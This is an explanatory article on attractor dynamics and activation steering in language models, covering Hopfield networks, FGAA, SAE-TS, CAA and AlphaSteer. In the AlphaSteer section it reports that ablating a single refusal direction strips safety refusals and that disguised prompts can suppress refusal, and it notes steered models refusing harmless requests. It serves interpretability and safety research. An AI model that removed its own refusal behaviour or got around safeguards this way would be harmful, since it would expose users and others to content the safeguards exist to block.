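# Attractor states and activation steering in large language models

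## What an attractor is, and what it would mean for a language model to have one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits its input into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, transforms those lists through a few dozen layers of arithmetic, and uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next piece. Activation steering changes what the model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the lists inside it. A suitable vector can make the model decline a question it would have answered, or switch from English to Chinese.

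An attractor is a state, or a set of states, toward which a process moves from nearby starting points and to which it returns after a small disturbance. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble rolling inside it. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and researchers have recently applied it to language models to describe text that falls into a loop, conversations that end up on the same subject wherever they began, and regions inside the network where later layers seem to cancel small disturbances. It is still not known whether steering works by moving a model into an attractor. If it does, one brief push could change the model's behaviour for the rest of a text, and a slightly too weak counter-push would not change it back. If it doesn't, the behaviour should fade once the pushing ends.

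### States, rules and basins

A dynamical system has a state, which is everything one needs to know about the system at a given moment, and an update rule, which turns the present state into the next one. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and a cycle is a sequence of states that the system repeats. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021), a review of attractor models in neuroscience, defines an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The basin of an attractor is the set of all starting points that lead to it, and a boundary separates two basins where they meet.

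A single number is enough to see all of this. Take the rule x → tanh(2x): double the number, then apply the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Three numbers stay put under this rule: zero, and roughly 0.957 and −0.957. A start at 0.1 develops like this over six steps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
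| x | 0.100 | 0.197 | 0.375 | 0.636 | 0.854 | 0.936 | 0.954 |

The slope of the rule at zero is 2, so the early steps, which start close to zero, nearly double the number. At 0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small distance from 0.957 to about a sixth of its size. In general, a fixed point of a rule on one number is stable if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is outside that range.

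If a disturbance moves the state from 0.957 to 0.857, it returns through 0.937 and 0.954 to 0.957. It also returns from 0.05, though this takes longer. From −0.05, it instead moves through −0.100, −0.197 and −0.374 and settles at −0.957. The positive numbers are the basin of 0.957, and the negative numbers are the basin of −0.957. Zero is the boundary, and two starting points just either side of it end up almost 2 apart. Flipping the sign of the rule, to x → −tanh(2x), turns the attractor into a cycle that alternates between 0.957 and −0.957.

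Mathematicians do not agree on one definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several and found most of them too restrictive. His own definition requires that a randomly chosen starting point have some chance of ending up in the set, and that no smaller set attract just as many starting points. It does not require a state to return after a small push. One of his examples is a rule on a circle that moves every point forward except the one at zero. A state pushed slightly forward from zero travels all the way around the circle before it returns. Milnor counts zero as an attractor, though most other definitions would not. For steering, the stricter sense seems more useful, because we want to know whether a model comes back from a small push without first going somewhere else.

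The word "attractor" also misleads people. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion*, revised in 2001, recount how a group of evolutionary biologists objected to it because it suggested to them a mechanism that controls the course of evolution. In mathematics, the word describes where typical paths go and doesn't imply that anything pulls them there.

### Hopfield's network

Attractors came into neural computing largely through *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982). The paper describes a network of units that are each either on or off. At random moments, a unit adds up the weights of its connections from the units that are on, then switches on if the total exceeds a threshold and off if it falls short. To store a pattern, Hopfield raised the weight between any two units that agree in that pattern and lowered it between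 any two that differ. The stored patterns then become stable states of the network, or nearly so, as long as there are not too many of them (recall breaks down at around 0.15 patterns per unit). A network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern settles into the complete pattern. Hopfield gave the example of a library reference, where a fragment with one author's name and the year should be enough to recall the full citation.

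Hopfield also measured the basins. With 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of random starts ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image. Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, so a network can have attractors that nobody stored in it. Starts that differed from the nearest stored pattern in five or fewer units reached it more than 90% of the time, but those that differed in twelve units reached it only 20% of the time. When he used random weights instead of stored patterns, fifty different starts would end in the same two or three states, and the network occasionally cycled between two states.

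Hopfield attributed all of his interesting results to strong back-coupling, meaning that each unit's output returns to it as input through the other units. Earlier perceptron-type networks mostly ran forward, from one group of units to the next, so activity did not circulate long enough to settle.

### The parts of a language model

Almost every large language model today is a transformer, which runs forward through its layers in a single pass. Its input is a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports two readings of the residual stream from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open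 model from Meta, for a total of 64 readings of 4,096 numbers each.

A layer contains two blocks. The attention block mixes into each token's activation some information from the tokens before it. The feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the step as

new state = old state + f(old state),

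where f stands for the two blocks together and differs from layer to layer. After the last layer the model converts the activation of the final token into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function by the name of softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again. A setting, the temperature, governs how often the draw goes to something other than the likeliest token.

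A direction is a unit vector in activation space, often one that researchers associate with a concept or a behaviour. The common way to find one is to compare averages, a method called difference of means. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a set of harmful and a set of harmless requests, recorded the activation at the token that closes the user's message, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector for refusal. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α is the steering strength. Experimenters usually have to tune α, because steering has no visible effect when it is too small and ruins the text when it is too large.

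Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another source of steering directions. An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers can then steer with features that seem to match the behaviour in question. Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA) builds its steering vector from features chosen this way, while AlphaSteer learns a change to activations that moves only some prompts toward refusal. Both methods can work even if the state they steer toward is not an attractor.

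### Three processes that could have attractors

At least three processes in a working model have a state and a rule: the pass through the layers, the generation of text token by token, and a conversation turn by turn. A claim about attractors means little until it names one of them. (Farid adds training, where the state is the model's weights. Steering leaves the weights alone, so training plays no part here.)

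In the pass through the layers, the state is the set of activations at one depth and the rule is the next layer. This fits the definition only loosely, because each layer has its own weights. A state that layer 10 leaves unchanged may well change at layer 11, so there may be no fixed point in the ordinary sense. The number of layers is also finite, usually between 6 and about 100 according to Farid, who concludes that ideas about where a process ends up after unlimited time must be replaced with finite-time versions. Under the tanh rule, for example, a process that starts at 0.1 is almost at its attractor after six steps, but one that starts at 0.001 has only reached 0.064. If the second process stopped there, its final state would be far from 0.957, even though it lies in that attractor's basin.

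One finite version comes from *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026), a study of why models produce fluent falsehoods. Cherukuri and Varshney define a centre at every layer as the average activation over a thousand uninformative inputs, such as empty strings and single words. They then ask whether an activation's distance from the centre shrinks by at least some constant factor at each layer in a block. If each layer multiplied the distance by 0.8, ten layers would leave about 11% of it, which is a sensible stand-in for "eventually" reaching the centre. But their basin is a ball around the centre with a radius that the researcher picks, whereas the rule alone determines the edge of a true basin. Under the tanh rule, for example, the basin of 0.957 is all positive numbers. Cherukuri and Varshney also point out that a model could not work if it shrank distances everywhere, because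 all inputs would then end in the same output, so any basins across the layers have to be local.

*Transformer Dynamics* gives some reason to treat depth as a kind of time. Most of the individual numbers in the residual stream correlate strongly from one layer to the next, so an activation seems to follow a path rather than jump about. But this correlation is weak evidence for attractors, because each layer adds to what is already there, which on its own produces some resemblance between neighbouring layers.

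Generation is a better fit in one respect, because the same network runs at every step and its output returns as input, which is the back-coupling that Hopfield relied on. But each new token depends on the entire text so far, so that text is the state, and since it only gets longer, generation never returns to an earlier state. When a model writes the same sentence forty times, only the recent stretch of text repeats, so Farid takes statements about loops to concern the most recent tokens. The random choice of each token also adds noise. For noisy systems in the brain, Khona and Fiete use a weaker standard, under which a system that starts near an attractor tends to flow toward it and then stays around it for a long time, even if an unlikely series of fluctuations eventually pushes it away. This standard also suits a model at an ordinary temperature.

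In a conversation, one step is a whole turn and the state is the transcript. If one speaker is a person, their replies are part of the update rule. Khona and Fiete assume a system that evolves autonomously, with no changing input from outside, and a person who keeps bringing up new subjects violates that assumption. Two models that talk only to each other come much closer to meeting it, as does one model that repeatedly rewrites its own output.

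An attractor in one of these processes does not imply an attractor in another. A model could cancel every small disturbance between layers 10 and 20 and still write varied text. It could also repeat a sentence forever without having a basin of attraction across its layers.

### Four tests

A steering vector that works does not show that there is a basin. Subtracting the average activation of one set of texts from that of another gives a vector whatever the layers do with activations along it, and that direction may cross several basins or none. Under the tanh rule, "upward" is a direction, but the effect of an upward push depends on where the state starts and how large the push is. From −0.957, a push of 0.5 fades away and a push of 1.0 changes where the state settles, while from 0.957 neither push has a lasting effect. Only further tests can show whether anything holds the state after a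 push, and four tests together cover the definition.

The most basic test for an attractor is whether a small push to the state dies out. A state can stay put without being an attractor. Under the rule x → x, every number stays where it is, but none attracts its neighbours. Researchers have found activation plateaus in transformers, regions where small pushes have little effect on later layers, but these plateaus alone don't show that there is an attractor. A push can persist while having little effect on the output, for instance because it points in a direction that the later layers barely use.

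If there is more than one basin, increasing the strength of a push should also reveal a threshold, below which the outcome stays the same and above which it switches. Without a boundary between basins, doubling the push should roughly double the effect. However, the text alone can easily show a threshold even when there is no boundary. A model that always writes its most likely token will switch abruptly from one word to another when their scores cross, even if the scores change smoothly. A jump in the words is therefore poor evidence unless the activations also jump, or return after pushes on either side of the jump.

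The test for convergence is whether different starting states lead to the same place. The standard example is Hopfield's fifty trials, which ended in two or three states. Khona and Fiete also say that a signature of attractors is that a system's states gather in a small part of the space available to them. The starting states must really differ, because similar answers to fifty prompts on the same subject show only that the prompts were similar.

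The last test, and the most important for steering, is persistence, which means that the state holds after the push stops. Neuroscientists care about persistence for the same reason. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) explains that self-sustaining activity can keep a memory of a visual stimulus after the stimulus has gone. In a related experiment, a mouse hears one of two tones, waits, and then reports which it heard by licking to one side, so the information about which way to lick must last through the silent delay.

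A constant push can closely imitate an attractor. For example, the rule x → tanh(0.5x) has weaker feedback, and its only attractor is zero. If we add 0.5 inside the brackets at every step, the state settles at about 0.688 from any start and returns there if something knocks it away, so it passes the tests of convergence and return. But it stays there only because of the push. When we remove the 0.5, the state drops to 0.331, then 0.164, then 0.082, and is soon close to zero.

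By comparison, under the original rule, x → tanh(2x), a state that starts at −0.957 moves to −0.724, −0.419 and 0.160 when 1 is added inside the brackets for three steps. After the push is removed, the state keeps climbing to 0.957 and stays there. A push of 0.5 would not have done this, however long it lasted, because the state would have settled near −0.80 and returned to −0.957 once the push ended. The two cases look much alike during the push, so an observer who never switches it off cannot tell them apart.

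Most steering experiments keep the vector on throughout. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the usual practice is to add it at every token position, in both the prompt and the answer. If a model refuses or writes in Chinese while the vector is being added, it may be in a basin, or the vector may be holding it there, and the text alone is not enough to tell which. Researchers can test this by steering for a few tokens and then stopping. Even then, the tokens the model wrote under steering remain in its context, and attention can still draw on the altered activations at those positions. If the model keeps refusing, it may be because it is completing the opening of a refusal already in its context, as it would if a person had typed those words.

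## Feature Guided Activation Additions: building a steering vector from chosen features

Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA) applies its steering vector from the first token to the last, as is usual. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to make two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, write about love, weddings or conspiracy theories. They never mention attractors or basins, but they measured how the models' output changes with steering strength and the angles between the vectors that different methods produce. A search for basins would need both measurements.

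### The methods FGAA builds on

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) is another name for taking the difference in mean activations between examples of desired and undesired behaviour. The resulting vector includes every difference between the two sets, even those unrelated to the behaviour.

Single-feature steering starts from an SAE instead. Each feature has a direction, its decoder vector, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation when that feature is active. To steer toward weddings, one finds a feature that is active on text about weddings and adds its decoder vector. Unfortunately, a feature can detect one thing and cause another. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the names of months, but when they steered with it, the model wrote the digits of years. (The feature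 responds only to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and a year often comes next.)

Their own method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), measures what vectors cause. They took 50,000 directions from a larger SAE, added each one to the model's activations and let the model write. They then fed the new text back through the model and recorded how much more active each SAE feature was than in text from the unsteered model. To these measurements they fitted a linear function, the effect approximator:

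ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector and ŷ is the predicted change in each of 16,384 features. Column M_j of the matrix M is the direction that should raise feature j the most for a push of a given length. The term b is the same for every vector, so it captures what steering does regardless of direction. The SAE-TS vector for feature j is then

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for length. The second term is there to push against those general side effects.

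When Chalnev and colleagues instead solved the equation for the x that raises feature j and leaves the other features unchanged, the average score over their nine goals fell from 0.36 to 0.12. They think their simpler formula works because of how they made the training data. They set the strength of each push so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5. A direction that disturbs many features reaches that limit with a weak push, so it shows only a small effect on any single feature. M_j is therefore already weighted toward directions with few side effects.

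### From twenty sentences to one vector

FGAA keeps the effect approximator but replaces the single hand-picked feature with a weighted set that a program chooses. For the goal "Love", Soo and colleagues wrote ten desired examples, such as "I love you", and ten undesired ones, such as "I don't care". The program computes

v_diff = average of f(h(x)) over desired examples − average of f(h(x)) over undesired examples

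where h(x) stands for the activations of example x at layer 12, and f(h(x)) for the SAE's feature values, averaged over the tokens of the example. The result is a list of 16,384 numbers, one per feature.

The order of these operations matters. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that computing the CAA vector first and then running the SAE on it can give a misleading decomposition, because an SAE can only add features, while a difference between two averages generally requires subtracting some too.

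The program then sets most of the numbers to zero. It drops every feature with an activation density above 0.01 (active on more than 1% of tokens), because such common features dominate the difference without being specific to the goal. It also drops features that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text, since these tended to leave artefacts in the output. It keeps the n₁ largest positive and n₂ largest negative values from the remaining features, and the result is v_target.

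Soo and colleagues list the "Love" features for n₁ = n₂ = 10, but the vectors they scored use no negative features and between one and eight positive ones, depending on the goal. In their trials on anger and praise, negative features often made things worse. They suggest that the positive examples of a concept resemble each other, while its negatives can be almost anything (the negative features for "Praise" include humour and crime), so pushing against them suppresses language the model needs. If "Love" used four features, the weights would be:

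| Feature, as labelled by GPT-4o-mini | Value | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Instances and expressions of love | 3.090 | 38% |
| Expressions of love and emotional connections | 1.754 | 21% |
| References to speaker's personal experiences | 1.690 | 21% |
| Coordinating conjunctions connecting clauses | 1.657 | 20% |

A fifth of the weight would go to conjunctions, probably because five of the ten loving sentences happen to contain the word "and" and none of the hostile ones do. A CAA vector made from the same sentences could contain the same accident, but nobody would see it in a list of raw activation values. FGAA uses a readable list of features, so one can find the conjunction feature and delete it.

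The last step converts the target features into a vector with the effect approximator, whose matrix Soo and colleagues write as W:

v_opt = W v_target / ‖W v_target‖ − Wb / ‖Wb‖

The paper reports that rescaling v_target first so that its absolute values sum to 1 works better than rescaling it to length 1, and says the reason is unclear. In the printed formula, this choice can't matter, because the first term is divided by its own length, which cancels any rescaling of v_target. Either the code differs slightly from the formula, or the improvement was noise.

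Finally, they scale the vector to length 1, multiply it by the steering strength α, which they call the steering scale, and add it to the residual stream at layer 12 at every token position. At a scale of 80, the added vector therefore has length 80. They chose layer 12 because it was the only layer with published effect approximators. It is near the middle of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers.

### The scores

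Soo and colleagues tested nine goals: anger, Christian evangelism, conspiracy, French, London, love, praise, wanting to die, and weddings. For each vector, the model wrote 100 completions of 33 tokens that all began with "I think". GPT-4o-mini then rated each text from 1 to 10 for behaviour (for example, whether it is about love) and for coherence (whether it is grammatical and makes sense). Soo and colleagues rescaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them, so a text that fails at either scores close to 0. A score of 1 is unattainable in practice, since Chalnev and colleagues, who designed the evaluation, found that even the unsteered 2B model gets only 0.64 for coherence.

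| Method | Average, 2B | Goals won, 2B | Average, 9B | Goals won, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGAA | 0.470 | 8 | 0.398 | 4 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 1 | 0.347 | 1 |
| CAA | 0.220 | 0 | 0.273 | 3 |
| Single SAE feature | 0.140 | 0 | 0.227 | 1 |

On the 2B model, FGAA's lead is large and fairly consistent, and the averages for the three older methods are close to those Chalnev and colleagues published. On the 9B model, more than half of FGAA's lead over SAE-TS comes from "Love" alone (0.544 against 0.288).

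The "Anger" scores on the 9B model show some of the noise in the results. The program selected a single feature for this goal, the same one that SAE-TS used, so the two methods had identical vectors, yet they scored 0.212 and 0.236. On four other goals, the gap between FGAA and the best other method is smaller than that, so the count of goals won on the 9B model doesn't mean much. Soo and colleagues also tried every n₁ from 1 to 8 for each goal and kept the best, which gave FGAA an advantage because the other methods have no such setting.

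### Later comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025, researchers disputed whether SAEs are worth using for steering. AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered answers for fluency, instruction following and inclusion of the concept, reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this. They used Stack Exchange posts, already tagged by users, to match features to topics, and they tuned the strength of each feature separately. SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B with these features came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than asking the model in the prompt. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and recommend it for research rather than for products.

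*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) found mixed results on the same family of models. Steering with a difference of means made Gemma-2-9B produce valid JSON in 97.6% of cases without any instruction to do so, compared with 43.9% for the best single SAE feature tried. Appending the word "JSON" to the prompt achieved 67.1%. However, Xie reports that SAE steering did better on mathematical reasoning.

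In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) also criticize FGAA's practice of keeping the top-scoring features. They took the 100 best features by four different measures and replaced half of them with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original. They attribute this to SAEs often splitting one concept across several similar features, some of which rank low but steer just as well. They also found that the gain of SAE methods over CAA depends on the model. On Llama-2-7B, the best SAE method successfully steered sentiment 65.6% of the time, compared with 45.0% for CAA. On Gemma-2-2B the figures were 50.0% and 42.5%, and on a task about conflicting knowledge CAA beat all four SAE methods.

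None of these comparisons included FGAA, so the evidence for its lead comes from a single paper that tested nine goals with one automated judge. The paper also measures in unusual detail how the output changes as steering strength increases.

### Strength, angle and length

Soo and colleagues measured the damage to the 2B model in two ways. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stays near its normal level until about scale 40, then rises for all four methods. Scores on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, change little until about scale 50, fall steeply between 50 and 150, and end near zero. Guessing on MMLU would give about 25%, so by then the model has probably stopped giving usable answers.

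Yet the samples presented as optimal come from scale 80 for "Love" on the 2B model and scale 120 for "Conspiracy" on the 9B model. At scale 80, the model writes sentences such as "I love my parents, and there is no one more special to me". The two results are compatible because the judge only checks whether 33 tokens are grammatical and on topic, and a model can pass that test after losing much of its ability to answer exam questions.

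How large is a push of 80? That depends on the length of the activation it is added to. If the push is at a right angle to an activation h, then

new length = √(‖h‖² + α²), and angle turned = arctan(α / ‖h‖).

| Scale α | New length, if ‖h‖ = 100 | Angle, if ‖h‖ = 100 | Angle, if ‖h‖ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 108 | 22° | 11° |
| 80 | 128 | 39° | 22° |
| 120 | 156 | 50° | 31° |

The lengths of 100 and 200 are illustrative, since Soo and colleagues give the length of the push but not of the activations. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that activations in Gemma-2-2B get longer with depth, so a push of the same scale changes the direction of early-layer activations more than late-layer ones. Lengths vary less within a layer, where *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5% to 13% of the mean for the same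 model.

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model, which may be another sign that Gemma's activations are long. The paper attributes the gap mainly to differences in how the two SAEs scale their decoder vectors, but its formula divides each decoder vector by its own length, which should remove such differences. Longer activations seem a more likely explanation. If they are also long at layer 12, the true angles for FGAA are smaller than those in the table.

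*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoid the problem by stating strength as a fraction of the activation's length. In any model, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as the activation, at a right angle to it, turns the activation by about 22°.

Angle and length also seem to have different effects. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the activations of seven models. The classifiers did about as well when every activation had the same length, but performed close to chance when given only the length, so the concept is mostly in the angle. Aparin and Gaintseva also turned activations until their cosine with the concept direction was 0.7. Making these activations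 20% longer improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on behaviour. If an activation of length 100 is at a right angle to the concept direction, adding a steering vector of length 98 along that direction gives the same cosine and makes the activation 40% longer. Changing the scale of a steering vector therefore changes both angle and length, and the added length can partly offset the damage from the turn.

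### Different vectors, similar effects

Soo and colleagues also compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The FGAA and SAE-TS vectors have an average similarity of 0.89 on the 2B model and 0.93 on the 9B model. For FGAA and CAA, the averages are only 0.23 and 0.26, which correspond to an angle of about 75°.

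Soo and colleagues take the first result to mean that the two methods independently arrive at similar solutions. But the methods are not very independent, because both subtract the same term, Wb/‖Wb‖. Suppose the parts that differ, a and c, have length 1 and are at right angles to this common term. Then the cosine between the finished vectors is (a·c + 1)/2, which is 0.5 even if a and c are at right angles to each other. Under that assumption, the reported 0.89 corresponds to a cosine of 0.78 between the parts that depend on the goal, so these parts are still similar, but less so than the finished vectors.

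For "Conspiracy" on the 9B model, CAA scored 0.420 and FGAA 0.413, although the cosine between their vectors is just 0.23. Perhaps both vectors push the activation into the same basin, a wide region of activation space that produces talk of conspiracies. A simpler possibility is that the vectors share a component. If two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.48 along some common direction, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.48² = 0.23. At scale 120, each would push the activation 58 units along that direction, which might be enough to explain the similar scores without a basin.

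Soo and colleagues did not run two tests that could separate these explanations. The first is to remove the common component from both vectors and steer with what remains of each. If the remainders still produced conspiracy theories, the common component could not be the whole reason. The second is to check whether activations pushed in the two directions move closer together in later layers.

Their table also contains evidence against a wide region. The FGAA and SAE-TS vectors for "Love" on the 9B model are only 26° apart, but the FGAA vector scored nearly twice as high. If the region were wide, both should land in it. (The score includes coherence, so it is possible that both vectors made the model write about love and one made it write badly.)

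### FGAA and the four tests

The FGAA experiments don't show whether a small push fades in later layers. Scales below 40 do little harm to perplexity or exam scores, but that could equally be because later layers cancel the push or because it survives and these measures are not sensitive to it. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the activations at later layers.

Soo and colleagues suggest that there is a universal threshold near scale 40. However, perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, and an exponential can make a smooth change look sudden. Suppose the loss rises by (α/100)² at scale α. Relative perplexity would then be 1.04 at scale 20, 1.17 at 40, 1.90 at 80 and 4.22 at 120. On a graph, this appears to turn sharply upward somewhere past 40, even though the loss rises smoothly throughout. All four methods also share this turning point, although CAA's vectors point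 in quite different directions from FGAA's. That looks more like a general limit on how large a push can be before the model's predictions degrade than like the edge of a basin. But each curve averages over the vectors for all nine goals, so it can't show whether anger and French, for example, turn upward at different scales.

A threshold in behaviour would be better evidence. Chalnev and colleagues plotted behaviour against steering scale for SAE-TS, and the behaviour score for "London" climbs from 0 to above 0.9. But each point is an average over 256 texts. The average could rise smoothly even if each text switched abruptly at a different scale, so these curves can't show whether there is a threshold.

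Testing for convergence requires texts that start differently, but Soo and colleagues started every scored text with the same two words. The closest result to convergence comes from SAE-TS. Above scale 160, the "London" vector made the 2B model write almost exclusively about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London, while at scale 100 the model also mentioned family homes and a television series. The texts became more alike, but they all had the same opening, and strong, constant steering can produce this without an attractor.

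FGAA adds its vector at every token, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would persist after steering stopped. Xie came a little closer to testing this. A constant push along an SAE feature often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie let the push fade, from a strength of 600 on the 2B model to about 1 after eight or nine tokens. The model still went on to solve arithmetic problems step by step. But by then the context already contained the beginning of a worked solution, and Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the prompt. Persistence could be tested similarly with FGAA by applying the "Love" vector for ten tokens, removing it, and letting the model write several hundred more.

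## AlphaSteer: pushing only some prompts toward refusal

FGAA adds the same vector for every prompt, which suits a model that should always write about weddings but not one that should refuse only harmful requests. AlphaSteer computes a separate push for each prompt and tries to make it zero for harmless ones. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as steering activations into a "region of refusal", which sounds like a basin. To judge whether it is one, we need to know how much of the behaviour comes from the push and how much from the model.

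### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and for each token that the chat format inserts after the user's message. They then kept the one vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. When they added this vector at the layer it came from, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, replied to a request for three benefits of yoga that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous. When they removed the activations' component along this direction at every layer, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

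Later studies found that refusal is less uniform than this suggests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53° to 66°. Yet steering along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction is enough to suppress refusals that come from safety training, but that even five do not reliably control refusal in general contexts.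 AlphaSteer targets refusals that come from safety training, so a single vector may be enough.

A fixed steering vector also makes the model refuse harmless requests. In tests on two small Qwen models, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the larger one refused 90% to 95% of unsafe requests at the best steering strengths. But its refusal rate on safe requests also rose with strength, reaching about 52% on one test set.

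One earlier solution, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), compares the activation with a learned vector and steers only if the similarity is on one side of a threshold. When Sheng and colleagues tried it, all three of their models scored 0% on two maths benchmarks because the maths questions fell on the side that triggers steering. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) independently found the same problem in a Llama model.

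### Replacing the vector with a matrix

AlphaSteer changes an activation h at a given layer to

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the steering strength and Δ is a square matrix with as many rows as h has numbers. Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. They compute r from harmful prompts alone, by subtracting the mean activation of those the model answered from the mean of those it refused. Kwon and colleagues, who build their vector in the same way, argue that this removes features of harmful subject matter that have nothing to do with refusing.

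To meet the first requirement, put the activations of many benign prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. The null space of H_b is the set of all vectors at right angles to every column. If each row of Δ is in the null space, then ΔH_b = 0 and the benign prompts stay where they are. The null space can be found from the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the benign activations along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no benign activation extends in that direction. With these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix Û, the projection matrix

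P = ÛÛᵀ

deletes everything outside the null space from any activation it multiplies.

The benign activations may have no true null space in practice. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, while an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 dimensions, so the prompts' activations probably extend at least a little in every direction. The method therefore treats the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. P keeps about 2,458 directions and removes the 1,638 in which the benign activations extend furthest, so benign prompts receive a small push rather than none.

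For the second requirement, they write Δ as Δ̃P and choose the Δ̃ that minimises

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

Here the columns of H_m are the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts, and every column of R is a copy of r. The first term measures how far the pushes are from r. The second penalises large entries, with α = 10 (α here is not the steering strength). The solution is

Δ̃ = RH_mᵀPᵀ(PH_mH_mᵀPᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

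where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for matrices that have none.

Because the columns of R are identical, this solution has a simpler form, which Sheng and colleagues do not mention. The matrix Δ equals rwᵀ for a single list of numbers w, so the steering rule becomes

h′ = h + λ(w·h)r.

At each layer, AlphaSteer therefore pushes every prompt along the same line as the plain refusal vector, and only the distance depends on the prompt. w·h acts as a harmfulness score, ideally 0 for benign prompts and 1 for harmful ones.

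A disguise that gets the model to answer a harmful request can suppress refusal but leave the signal for harmfulness in place, which may be why such a score still works. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. All benign prompts are at (1, 0), all harmful ones are at (1, 1), and the refusal vector is (−1, 2). The benign activations lie along the first axis, so the null space is the second axis. P therefore replaces the first number with zero, which turns the benign point into (0, 0) and the harmful point into (0, 1).

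With N harmful prompts, the least-squares solution gives w = (0, N/(N + α)). For N = 2,000 and α = 10, the second entry is 0.995. At a strength of λ = 1, three activations would move as follows:

| Activation h | Score w·h | Push | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.498 | (−0.498, 0.995) | (0.502, 1.495) |
| (1, 1) | 0.995 | (−0.995, 1.990) | (0.005, 2.990) |

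The benign point does not move, whereas the plain refusal vector would have moved it to (0, 2). The harmful point receives 99.5% of r, and the point halfway between them receives half as much. The push has no threshold, so if a model suddenly began to refuse as its prompt moved gradually from benign to harmful, the jump would have to come from the model's later layers or its choice of tokens.

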